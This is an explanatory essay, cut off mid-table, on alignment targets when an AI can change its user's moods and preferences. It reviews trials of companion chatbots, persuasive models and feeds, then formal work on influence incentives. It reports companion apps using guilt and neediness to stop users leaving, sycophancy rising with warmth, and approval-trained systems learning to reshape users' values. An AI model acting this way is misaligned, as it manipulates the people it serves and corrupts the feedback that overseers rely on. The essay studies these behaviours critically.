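# Alignment targets when an AI can adjust the user's own dispositions

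## What is the problem when a system can change the person it serves?

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act in accordance with human wishes, interests or values. In most of this work, researchers start with a person who wants certain things and ask how a machine could learn what those things are and help bring them about. This approach is harder to apply when the machine can also change the person. A chatbot can talk someone out of an ambition, a social media feed can change what someone worries about, and an electrode in the brain can shift a mood. Any of these may also change the standard by which the person later judges the machine.

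Here is an invented case. Ana is anxious, largely about a promotion that she badly wants, and she asks an AI system to make her calmer. Three months later she is calmer, and she no longer wants the promotion. Earlier Ana would have objected to this outcome if anyone had described it to her. She asked for help with her nerves, and she took it for granted that she would go on wanting the thing she was nervous about. Later Ana is content. She has the calm she asked for and does not miss the ambition. (The two names mark one woman before and after a change, with no claim that she has become somebody else.)

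If Ana wants a promotion, a system can leave her without an unmet wish in two ways. It can help her get the job, by coaching her for the interview or recommending her to her employer, or it can change her so that she no longer wants it. Only the first can fulfill her wish, but a system that checks only for remaining dissatisfaction will record the same success either way. If Ana gets the job, she can judge whether it meets the hopes she started with, but if the system has removed her wish for it, she will judge the result using preferences the system has changed.

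Suppose the company behind the system asks Ana to rate it out of ten at the end of the three months, and she gives it nine. If she had been told at the start exactly how those months would go, she would have given it two. She has the same facts both times but weighs them differently. A company that asks only at the end sees the nine and misses the two, which matters a good deal if it also trains its systems on users' approval.

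*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest published parallel, in which Alice, who has health problems, asks an assistant to help her live more healthily. Its developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries raises satisfaction more than encouraging her to eat well. So it soothes her, and ends up supporting her unhealthy eating. "Final Alice" is sincerely satisfied with an outcome that would horrify "initial Alice". Her case is easier than Ana's in one respect, because a critic can point out that the assistant disregarded Alice's request, whereas Ana's system did what she asked.

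### What the system serves, and what it can alter

An *alignment target* is whatever people intend an AI system to serve or aim at. When someone asks a travel assistant for the cheapest train to Leeds, the target is that person's wish for a cheap ticket. Engineers sometimes use the term more narrowly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) use it to mean a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function, the formula that training tries to maximise. The wider sense is more useful here because the problem arises before anyone writes a formula.

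An AI could be aligned to several different targets, even when nobody's mind changes. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) uses a list of five from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. Ana instructed the system to make her calmer. She presumably intended to be calm enough to go after the promotion without losing sleep. She preferred the promotion to staying where she was. But staying may have been in her interest if the new post would have made her ill, and her values (a belief that people should use their talents, say) might count for or against staying. The system carried out her instruction but defeated her intention. By the third month, though, Ana no longer has that intention, so checking the system against her current wishes will reveal nothing wrong.

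Großmann distinguishes the problem that the target moves from the problems of choosing a target and finding out what people want. When the system causes the movement, Großmann calls it "performative target shift". The usual methods don't account for a moving target because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, they represent a person's preferences by a single fixed reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or actions. Their own model instead uses a "cognitive state" that can change and that includes anything affecting how the person evaluates what the system does, such as beliefs, emotions and preferences. This definition is broad enough to cover both the feeling that Ana's request was about and the want involved in her loss.

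A *disposition*, like the one that changed in her, is a standing tendency to feel, attend, want or act in certain ways, such as reliably losing one's temper in traffic. Here the term covers moods, patterns of attention, traits and preferences.

Psychologists usually define a *mood* as lasting longer than an emotion and having no particular object. Feeling flat and irritable all Sunday is a mood, whereas anger at a driver who has just cut in is an emotion. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* (2025) adds that people experience moods without being aware, at the time, of where they come from. *Mood effects on semantic processes* (2022) describes mood as a mild, diffuse background state that shapes how people process what they encounter. It may therefore be hard to adjust a user's mood on request without also changing their judgement.

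*Attention* is what a person notices and keeps coming back to, as when the owner of a sick dog hears every cough. A *trait* is a disposition that lasts for months or years, such as conscientiousness. A *preference* ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) distinguishes several layers of preference: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and values. A man on a diet may want the cake, aim to lose weight, think of himself as someone who keeps his word, and care most about living to see his grandchildren. A system that serves one layer can easily work against another.

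In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from *second-order desires*, which are desires to have or not to have a certain desire. Pomona College course notes give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes she didn't want it. Frankfurt used the term *second-order volition* for wanting a certain desire to move one to act. A doctor who wants to feel an addict's craving to understand patients, but never wants to take the drug, has a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

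Ana asked to change a mood, which is not a second-order desire in this sense. A wish to care less about her career would have been one, and if she had held it, she would have had little reason to complain about the outcome. But she had no such wish. At most, she wanted to keep caring about her career, and had never said so because nothing had yet threatened that.

### Routes of influence

The case doesn't specify what kind of system Ana used, but what she could have noticed or resisted depends on how it worked. The table lists typical cases, though individual drugs, devices and conversations vary a great deal.

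| Route | Speed | Awareness | Reversibility | Through the person's reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk | Minutes for an opinion, months for a habit of thought | She knows about the conversation, less often about its cumulative effect | She can think again, but nobody can take the conversation back | Yes when it consists of arguments; flattery and pressure go round them |
| Choice of what is shown | Usually gradual, over many sessions | Low: she sees the items and not what the feed omits | She can stop looking; new interests and worries may stay | Partly: she can reason about the items, seldom about the selection |
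| A relationship | Weeks or months | She notices the fondness more readily than its pull on her judgement | She can leave, sometimes at the price of grief | Partly: attachment changes how much weight she gives to advice |
| Drugs | Minutes for some sedatives, weeks for most antidepressants | She knows that she takes them; slow changes may escape her | Most effects fade after stopping, though withdrawal can be hard | No, though she can reflect on the effects and stop |
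| Electrical stimulation | Seconds to months, depending on the effect | She knows about the device but may not feel an adjustment | Switching off takes minutes; removing an implant takes surgery | No, with the same proviso |

The common distinction between talk that works on the mind and drugs or electrodes that work on the brain does not hold up. Focquaert and Schermer (2015), in *Moral Enhancement*, discussed it with Christoph Bublitz of the University of Hamburg, who objected that every intervention, including talk therapy, begins as a physical process in the brain. Calling some interventions more "direct" does not help much either. Bublitz compares watching psychedelic patterns on a large screen with swallowing a pill that produces the same visions. The pill has to pass through digestion and cross the blood-brain barrier, while the light only has to reach the retina, so by that measure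 the screen is more direct.

Focquaert and Schermer conceded this and argued that the difference lies in how a change comes about. Talk therapy requires the person to take part, and she can consider each change as it happens. With drugs, and even more so with deep brain stimulation (electrical pulses from electrodes implanted in the brain), they think abrupt or concealed changes are more likely to compromise her reflection, though they do not say it becomes impossible. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021) objects more strongly to biomedical attempts to improve people's moral attitudes, arguing that they bypass reasoning and leave a person a passive recipient even when she has agreed to them.

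Effort is an imperfect guide, however. In Bublitz's examples, a cinema audience may watch passively while a film changes its view of refugees, and someone who has taken LSD may spend hours working through what the drug has brought up. It seems better to ask whether an influence works by offering considerations that the person could examine and reject. Words do not automatically pass that test. A conversational system can argue with Ana, but it can also choose which facts she hears and come to seem like someone she would hate to disappoint. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, warn that users may grow attached to a system, feel indebted to it or wish to please it. They add that such a relationship affects both what the user wants and how she perceives the system's performance, and conclude that this makes alignment "a non-stationary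 target".

Changes made through conversation can be harder to reverse than changes made by a brain stimulator. As Bublitz observes, the effects of psychotherapy build up slowly, touch many parts of a person and have no off switch, whereas a doctor can turn down a stimulator's voltage in minutes. If Ana's calm had come from a stimulator, she could in principle have turned it off for a week to see whether the promotion began to matter to her again. She can't run that test after three months of soothing conversation. But an off switch would protect her only if she had some reason to use it, and by then she is content.

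### Open loops, closed loops and the set point

It also matters how often someone decides on the next adjustment. A heater without a thermostat is an open loop, because it runs at whatever level someone last chose, however warm the room becomes. Adding a thermostat makes it a closed loop. The householder chooses a *set point* once, say 20 degrees, and the device then measures the room's temperature, compares it with the set point and turns the heat on or off.

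Most brain stimulation so far has been open-loop. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* (2025) defines this as stimulation at fixed parameters that do not adjust to the patient's state. The clinician can change the settings later, but *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* (2018) explains that the feedback comes from the patient's own account of how she feels. She therefore has a say in every change.

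A closed-loop device adjusts its own stimulation. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* (Lu and Miao, 2026) describes how it senses a signal from the body, works out what state the signal indicates, compares that state with the desired one and changes the stimulation accordingly. Some controllers fire when a reading crosses a threshold, while others adjust continuously. A closed-loop epilepsy implant responds in roughly a tenth to half a second, far too fast for anyone to approve each pulse. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* (Haag, Starke and colleagues, 2025) notes that closed loops already deliver insulin to people with diabetes, but raises the concern that brain devices may blur the line between what a patient does voluntarily and what the device drives.

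An assistant could run a loop of this sort without electrodes. It could estimate Ana's tension from her messages, answer more soothingly when the estimate rises, and hold back news about work until it falls. Neural sensors would add another source of readings. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Governing neuro-AI* (September 2026), a statement from the European Commission's independent ethics advisers, describes systems that could infer hidden mental states and shape cognition through continuous feedback. It also notes that these capabilities remain uneven.

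The thermostat is a poor guide in two respects. It measures temperature more or less directly, while a device that regulates calm has to rely on a proxy, such as a brain rhythm or the wording of a message. Heating a room to 20 degrees also rarely changes how warm the householder thinks it should be, whereas making someone calmer can change how calm they want to be. Suppose Ana sets her calm at seven out of ten while she still wants a promotion, planning to turn it down if it starts to interfere with anything she cares about. At seven she stops caring about the promotion, so she sees no reason to turn the dial down.

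### Why a ban on influence does not help

A system that serves people's wishes is unlikely to leave those wishes unchanged. Kanwal and Tran call the prevention of all influence "an implausible goal", and the evidence they collect supports them. Even asking people what they want can affect the answer. In a well-known experiment, people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when they were told the chance of survival instead of the chance of death, although the odds were identical. An assistant that offers options has to choose their wording and order.

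People also don't generally want to live free of influence. Schools try to make children fairer and more patient. Public health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive, and a therapist who treats a phobia hopes the patient will come to want things she used to avoid. Good advice may change someone's aim. A rule that forbade every change of preference would exclude what happened to Ana, but it would exclude all of these as well. It would also have ruled out her original request, since making a person calmer changes her.

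A narrower rule would let the system change only what the person has asked it to change. This would be better than no rule, but it assumes that dispositions can be changed separately. Bublitz points out that the effects of an intervention may come in a bundle, so that the person must take all of them or none, and that how specific the effects are is an empirical matter. Perhaps the same restlessness that kept Ana awake also made her want the promotion. If so, the system could not have removed her sleeplessness without also removing her desire for the promotion, and could at most have warned her.

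The remaining problem is to distinguish acceptable from unacceptable influence, and a target defined as satisfying expressed wants doesn't help. Kanwal and Tran argue that such a target cannot tell a system that respects people's agency from one that gets its way by shaping what they come to want. We would expect the later Ana to be content in either case.

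## How much can conversation, feeds and companion apps change a person?

Ana's case supposes that three months with a calming system can end an ambition. Researchers experimenting on real systems have looked for smaller changes and mostly found smaller effects, but their results show what changes easily in a person. The best evidence comes from randomised trials. Researchers assign people to different systems by chance, so later differences between the groups probably come from the systems and not from who chooses to use them.

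### Mood and attachment

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most comprehensive trial of AI companionship so far. The team wanted to vary how strongly a chatbot seeks a relationship with its user. Relationship-seeking here covers humour, displays of emotion, claims to have had experiences, personal disclosures and signs of being invested in the user.

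The researchers set the dose with a *steering vector*. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to the activations at one layer to shift the model's writing in a chosen direction. They replace the activations A with A + λv, where v is the vector and the multiplier λ (lambda) is the dose. At +1, the model writes like an eager friend. At 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1, which subtracts the vector, it is cold and formal.

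To find v, the team assembled about 16,000 pairs of replies, each pair containing a warm and a cold reply to the same message. They then trained v so that adding it made warm replies more likely and cold ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. This is more complicated than writing an instruction to be friendly, but harder for users to override. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models working from instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. In a preliminary study, 297 people found the model more relationship-seeking, but no less coherent, as λ rose.

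The vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Sycophancy scores rose from 37% at the coldest setting tested to 89% at the warmest, though these settings covered a somewhat wider range than the main trial used. Some of the effects described below may therefore come from flattery rather than warmth.

For the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomised which of five doses each person received, whether the conversations dealt with emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier sessions. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation and answered a survey a month later, which helps distinguish the effects of a month of conversations from those of a single one.

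The results depend on psychologists' distinction between *liking*, the pleasure an experience gives, and *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but someone can keep reaching for a phone game weeks after it stopped being fun.

In their first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants tired of the relationship-seeking models and partly because they grew fonder of the others. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

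Measures of wanting held up better. Each week participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished, a measure called separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all doses, and faster with the more relationship-seeking models, while the sense of being understood declined. Most of the rise came in the last week, so it may partly reflect participants' knowledge that they were about to lose access to the model. People who had used relationship-seeking models also rated their likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future about 6 points higher. In the single-conversation group, the dose had no detectable effect on that intention a month later.

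Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at about λ = 0.5, and the full dose put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 commercial and open models on the same scale. The median model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, already fairly close to the dose that produced the most attachment, and the trend across releases was upward.

The dose made no discernible difference to scores on standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness, social contact and wellbeing. The estimated effect on emotional health was zero, give or take about a twentieth of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people ordinarily differ from one another). Participants did feel a little better straight after talking to a warm model, by about 2.5 points, but that benefit shrank over the month. People assigned to talk about emotional matters ended the month in slightly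 worse emotional health than those who talked about policy. Comparison with the single-conversation group suggests that the policy group had improved and the emotional group had stayed the same, but the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random.

About 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern the averages hide. Giving people a warm model instead of a cold one produced one extra case of this pattern for every 23 people, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also emotional. The researchers call the pattern a signal of dependency, but they inferred it from the slopes of people's ratings, and it is far from a clinical diagnosis. The main comparisons were also between warm models and deliberately cold ones, so they probably overstate the difference a user would notice when switching from an ordinary assistant to a companion.

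Even so, the trial bears directly on Ana's problem, because a month with the product strengthened a preference, the wish for AI companionship, without a matching gain in pleasure or health. The effect was small, but a company that then asked these users whether they wanted a companion would be measuring demand that its own product had helped create.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, reports a trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers divided them among nine conditions, combining three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more expressive voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal and free choice). Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell very slightly over the month. Every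 participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could have caused either change.

The differences between conditions were small too. Voice users ended up a little less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users, though this advantage disappeared with heavy use. People who spent longer with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels. This result drew the most concern, but participants chose their own hours, and someone having a bad month may talk to a chatbot more because of it.

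The two trials seem to disagree about whether personal conversations make users more dependent. In the ChatGPT trial, personal conversations were associated with slightly lower dependence than free conversation. Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations increased reliance by almost 9 points compared with conversations about policy. But the trials used different comparison groups and measured different things. Kirk and colleagues asked about using the model's advice and wishing to consult it between sessions, while the ChatGPT trial asked about distress at separation and a feeling of needing the chatbot. It would be rash to generalize from either trial about whether intimate topics create attachment.

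Short trials without a suitable comparison can also overstate a product's benefit. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants used a companion chatbot daily for a week and felt less lonely after each session. Loneliness also declined in the control group, perhaps because people felt cared for when researchers checked in each day. The chatbot users still reported less loneliness than the control group on most days, so the chatbot had some benefit, but a before-and-after figure alone would have exaggerated it.

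Companion apps can also use manipulation to keep people from leaving a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular apps by having a language model play the user, chat for four exchanges and then say goodbye, 200 times with each app. Five of the apps responded manipulatively to an average of 37% of farewells, ranging from 14% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. Their tactics included guilt, neediness and hints of something still to be said. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, used no such tactics.

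The same team then tried such replies on 1,161 American adults who had just spent fifteen minutes with a chatbot. After an ordinary goodbye, people stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages. When the chatbot said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. The researchers traced the extra messages to curiosity and anger, and found no sign that enjoyment or guilt played a part. Most people who wrote back repeated that they were leaving. The tactic changed people's behaviour for a minute or two, but not their character. Still, time spent with a companion is poor evidence that the user values that time. In a further experiment, the same tactics made people more inclined to give up the app.

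### Opinions and attention

Conversation can move political opinions further than it moved any of the wellbeing scores. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people almost 12 points relative to a control group that had no such conversation.

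A month after the first experiment, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original effect, which is probably about 4 points. That is substantial for nine minutes, but each participant was judging a specific policy statement, and some may have given it little thought before. Changing someone's rating of one policy is also much easier than changing what they care about.

In these experiments, giving the models personal information to tailor their messages, a method many people fear, added less than half a point of persuasion. Packing the conversation with facts and evidence worked best, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. At least in form, this is influence through reasons a person can examine. But the techniques that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

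Training chatbots for persuasion also made them more persuasive. The researchers built a second model to predict how far a reply would shift a person's opinion, then had the chatbot generate at least a dozen candidate replies each turn and send the one with the highest predicted shift. With this method, a small open model that could run on a laptop moved people about 9 points instead of about 6, matching a much larger commercial model. A developer who rewards changes of mind can therefore get more of them without spending much.

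Feeds can shift political feelings too. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested this without the platform's help. Their 1,256 participants, all American X users, installed a browser extension that rearranged the feed as it loaded. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved those posts far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their usual feed.

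Participants answered questions in their feed about how they felt. Anger fell by 5 points on a 100-point scale and sadness by nearly 4 when people saw fewer hostile posts, and both rose by similar amounts when they saw more. Calm and excitement did not change. After the experiment, participants who had seen fewer hostile posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-degree scale, and those who had seen more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters said they had not noticed the extension affecting their experience of X.

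The shifts in anger and sadness did not show up in a survey after the experiment, and Piccardi and colleagues concluded that they were probably short-lived. The survey was also less sensitive, because people had to recall a whole week and answer on a five-point scale. Either way, the feed changed people's feelings about a group for longer than it demonstrably changed their mood.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five experimental feeds with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. The feeds promoted material such as posts likely to appeal to both parties, posts that went against political stereotypes, or reliable news. Averaged over all five feeds, hostility between the parties fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap in warmth between a person's own party and the other narrowed by about 1.5 degrees. The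 researchers found no effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side or knowledge of the news.

The longer experiment produced no larger a change than the one-week experiment. This is evidence against the idea that small daily nudges from a feed must add up to a new outlook, but it is not conclusive. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants' feeds on their phones were unchanged, and the feeds it produced were milder than one designed to provoke. Only 3,739 people answered the last survey.

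Other experiments have had mixed results. Several large ones changed how Facebook and Instagram feeds worked and detected no effect on political attitudes. By contrast, *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that assigned X users to a chronological or an algorithmic feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching people to the algorithmic feed made them more active and moved their opinions in a conservative direction. A feed's effect evidently depends on what its algorithm promotes.

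These experiments reveal surprisingly little about attention, even though feeds exist to direct it. The researchers recorded minutes of use in detail and found that, with the experimental feeds, people spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds a day more on X. But time on a platform doesn't show what someone notices and dwells on once the screen is off, which is where a changed habit of attention would matter most.

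### Lasting traits

The best evidence that software can help change a personality trait comes from people who asked for the change. Psychologists commonly describe personality by five broad traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness to experience, and negative emotionality (a tendency to worry and low mood, also called neuroticism). In *Changing Personality Traits with the Help of a Digital Personality Change Intervention*, Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues (2021) tested a coaching app called PEACH on 1,523 adults in Switzerland. Each participant chose one trait to increase or decrease, and for three months a chatbot sent them small tasks, explanations, feedback and encouragement.

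In *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention* (Allemand, Olaru and colleagues, 2024), 26.7% of the participants wanted less negative emotionality, which is close to what Ana asked for. 26.1% wanted to be more conscientious and 24.6% wanted to be more extraverted.

People who wanted more of a trait reported an increase of 0.52 standard deviations, and those who wanted less reported a decrease of 0.58. An increase of that size would move someone from the middle of a group to above roughly 70% of it. Friends, relatives and partners reported a smaller increase (0.35) in participants who wanted more of a trait, and the decrease they reported in those who wanted less (0.22) could have been due to chance. Both participants and observers still reported the changes three months after the coaching ended.

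These effects are large by the standards of the companion and feed trials, but they should be discounted somewhat. The control group waited only one month before getting the app, so the rest of the coaching and the follow-up had no untreated comparison group. Many people also dropped out. The analysis in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention* (Olaru, Stieger and colleagues, 2022) included only 552 people who completed the questionnaire at the end of the three months, 36% of those who started. Those who found the app useless were presumably less likely to stay. A one-year follow-up suggested that the changes had lasted or even continued, but it had the same dropout problem.

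Olaru and colleagues also found that people changed on only some components of each trait. People who wanted to be more extraverted became much more sociable, by their own account, but did not change on the other components of extraversion. Those working on conscientiousness became more organised and productive but no more responsible. Observers' reports, analysed separately for each of the three most popular goals, showed small changes that were not statistically significant. Three months of reflecting on their personality may also change how people answer questions about it, which would raise self-reports without any change that a friend could see.

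The PEACH participants put considerable effort into changing themselves. Allemand and colleagues followed 679 of them weekly. When participants reported more insight, more use of their strengths and more practice of new behaviour than usual, they tended to be more extraverted and emotionally stable the following week. This makes PEACH a poor model for a system that changes someone without her noticing. If practice drives the change, a person who isn't trying may change much less.

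Human coaching has produced a similar result on a smaller scale. *Improving conscientiousness through a smartphone app and telecoaching intervention* (Jaworski, Balconi and colleagues, 2025) tested an app combined with regular calls from a coach over 12 weeks. Forty-four participants, who were older adults and people with multiple sclerosis, finished the study. The average conscientiousness score rose from 40.2 to 44.5 among the 20 who had coaching, about a quarter of a standard deviation, and stayed roughly level among those on the waiting list. On a second questionnaire, the difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance. The team plans to test whether AI can take over the coach's role.

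Trials in neighbouring areas have so far given little evidence that modern chatbots do better than PEACH, which predates the current generation of language models. In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, either with or without a language-model coach. Those with the coach spent more than five times as long in the app, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves when they missed a goal. Both groups became more active, with no clear advantage for the coached group, though the trial was too small to rule one out.

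Larger experiments have found a similar gap between helping people plan and getting them to act. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (Schimpf, Christoforakos and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots on 543 people. The versions that gave feedback helped people write more specific goals and better plans, but did not make them more committed to the goals or more determined to act on the plans. In *Vibe Interventions* (Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote a custom app on the spot for each participant who wanted to walk more, eat better or cut down on screen time. Among 300 people who each had a single session, the custom apps did no better than a standard one on any outcome the researchers had specified in advance. These trials measured plans, attitudes and exercise rather than personality, so they are only indirect evidence about traits.

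### How long a study would have to run

Existing systems can shift feelings, attachments and opinions over days or weeks, and an app can probably help willing people change a trait. No trial described here has shown a large, unchosen change of character like Ana's, but most of the trials could not have detected one. The table compares how long people used each system, when the researchers last measured the result, and whether participants had asked to change.

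| Trial | Length of use | Last measurement | Change chosen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | About nine minutes | One month later | No |
| Piccardi and colleagues | One week | The day after the study ended | No |
| Kirk and colleagues, main trial | Four weeks | The last day of use | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | The end of the trial | No |
| Stray and colleagues | Six months | Shortly before the feeds returned to normal | No |
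| Stieger and colleagues | Three months | Three months after coaching ended | Yes |

Chatbot trials typically last four weeks, and *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) gives a range of three to five weeks for earlier ones. Traits last for months or years, so a trial that ends on the last day of use cannot show that a trait has changed. Someone who feels calm after talking to a soothing chatbot every evening may have become a calmer person, or the effect may be temporary. To find out, researchers would have to check whether the calm lasts after the person stops using the chatbot.

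Psychotherapy gives some indication of how quickly conversation can change traits. Olaru and colleagues describe a review of 207 clinical studies in which patients' traits changed as a side effect of treatment for other problems, mainly towards less neuroticism and more extraversion. Most of the change came in the first weeks, and it levelled off after eight to ten. Conversation can evidently alter traits that nobody set out to alter, although these patients were seeking help and few would have objected to the changes. If chatbots worked as quickly as therapists, three months of use would be enough to reveal an effect. But personality ordinarily develops much more slowly, and people may keep a companion app for years, so a convincing study would need at least three months of use, preferably a year, followed by another year without the system.

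Such a study would also need a group with no chatbot, reports from people who know the participants, and a record at the start of what each participant cares about. Without that record, researchers couldn't tell whether someone had lost an ambition. The study would need many participants because the effect might well be small. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each of two groups at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between them. If people dropped out at the rate they did from PEACH, each group would have to start with about 4,400. Kirk and colleagues paid their participants and kept about 90% of them for a month, which suggests that payment could reduce the number needed at the start.

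Even a study of that size could miss the people most at risk. OpenAI analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found that emotional use was rare and that a small group accounted for much of it. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* points out that averaging over all users may hide effects on such a group. To find out whether a chatbot can change someone as much as Ana's system changed her, researchers would have to recruit heavy users deliberately and follow them separately.

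## What does an AI learn when it is rewarded by people it can change?

The trials in the previous section measured how far existing systems change people, but not which changes a system would learn to bring about if its developers rewarded it for the approval of the people it changes. In training, developers score what a system does and adjust it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the score is a user's approval, the system can raise it by meeting her standards or by changing them. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises approval, even if no developer intended the system to change her standards.

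Carroll and colleagues extended a standard mathematical model of decision-making to work out when this would happen. They then used the extended model to compare eight possible definitions of serving a person whose preferences change.

### A model in which preferences can change

AI researchers commonly describe a task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, s, which are the situations the system can face, and a set of actions, a. A transition function, T, gives the probability of each next state, s′, after each action, and a reward function, R, scores every step. The system chooses actions using a rule called a policy, π. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps.

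Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, θ (theta). Each θ has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′), which gives the score a person in cognitive state θ would award when action a leads from s to s′. The transition function becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′. One action can therefore change both the situation and how the person scores it. Ana, for example, rates her three months a two under one θ and a nine under another.

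People also change without an AI's influence, and Ana might have lost interest in the promotion anyway. The model therefore compares each policy with π_noop ("no operation"), under which the system does nothing at every step. The no-influence baseline is how the person would have developed under π_noop. A policy influences the person if the probabilities of the sequences of cognitive states she might go through differ from that baseline, that is, if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop). An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences the person. This definition doesn't require intent, so an objective that rewarded random behaviour would qualify if behaving randomly happened to unsettle the user.

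The paper calls a situation *normatively ambiguous* when no single policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. If all of Ana's possible selves agreed on what the system should do, it would hardly matter which one the system served.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a believer by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores exposure at −100 in his natural state and +100 once converted. In an appendix example with the same mathematical structure, doing nothing scores +10 in the natural state and −100 in the converted one. The case is normatively ambiguous because natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, while converted Bob wants it always to show them.

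Suppose the system maximises the sum of Bob's satisfaction as he feels it at each step. Exposure scores −100 at the first step, when natural Bob is still the judge, and 100 at every later step. Over H steps it totals −100 + 100(H − 1), while doing nothing totals 10H. Doing nothing scores higher over one step (10 against −100) and two steps (20 against 0), but exposure scores higher over three steps (100 against 30) and ten steps (800 against 100). Over three or more steps, the system would therefore convert Bob even if nobody involved wanted more conspiracy theorists, because his later approval outweighs his original objection in the sum.

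A defender of this sum could reply that natural Bob's score is too mild, and that he ought to object more strongly the longer his conversion would last. Carroll and colleagues answer that converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each would keep escalating to outweigh the other. Adding up the scores makes sense only if a seven means the same in one state of a person as in another, which philosophers and economists dispute.

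### Eight objectives

A designer choosing a target for someone like Bob must decide whose scores count at each step. In the table, Rₜ(θ) is the score that a person in state θ gives to step t, and θ₀ and θ_H are the person's states at the start and end. Under each target, the system maximises the expected value of the total shown. The last three columns give the best policy for Bob, who starts in his natural state, and for two other people. Derek wants to be a poet but would dislike the life. The feed user enjoys clickbait at first and then loses trust in the feed.

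| Objective | What to maximise | Bob | Derek | Feed user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ Rₜ(θₜ) | Convert him | Leave him alone | News, then clickbait at the last step |
| Final | Σ Rₜ(θ_H) | Convert him | Push him, then stop at the last step | News |
| Initial | Σ Rₜ(θ₀) | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ \| π_noop) Rₜ(θ) | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait |
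| Constrained real-time | Σ Rₜ(θₜ), using only policies that keep to the no-influence baseline | Leave him alone | Leave him alone | News |
| Myopic | Rₜ(θₜ), one step at a time | Leave him alone | Push him | Clickbait until the user loses faith |
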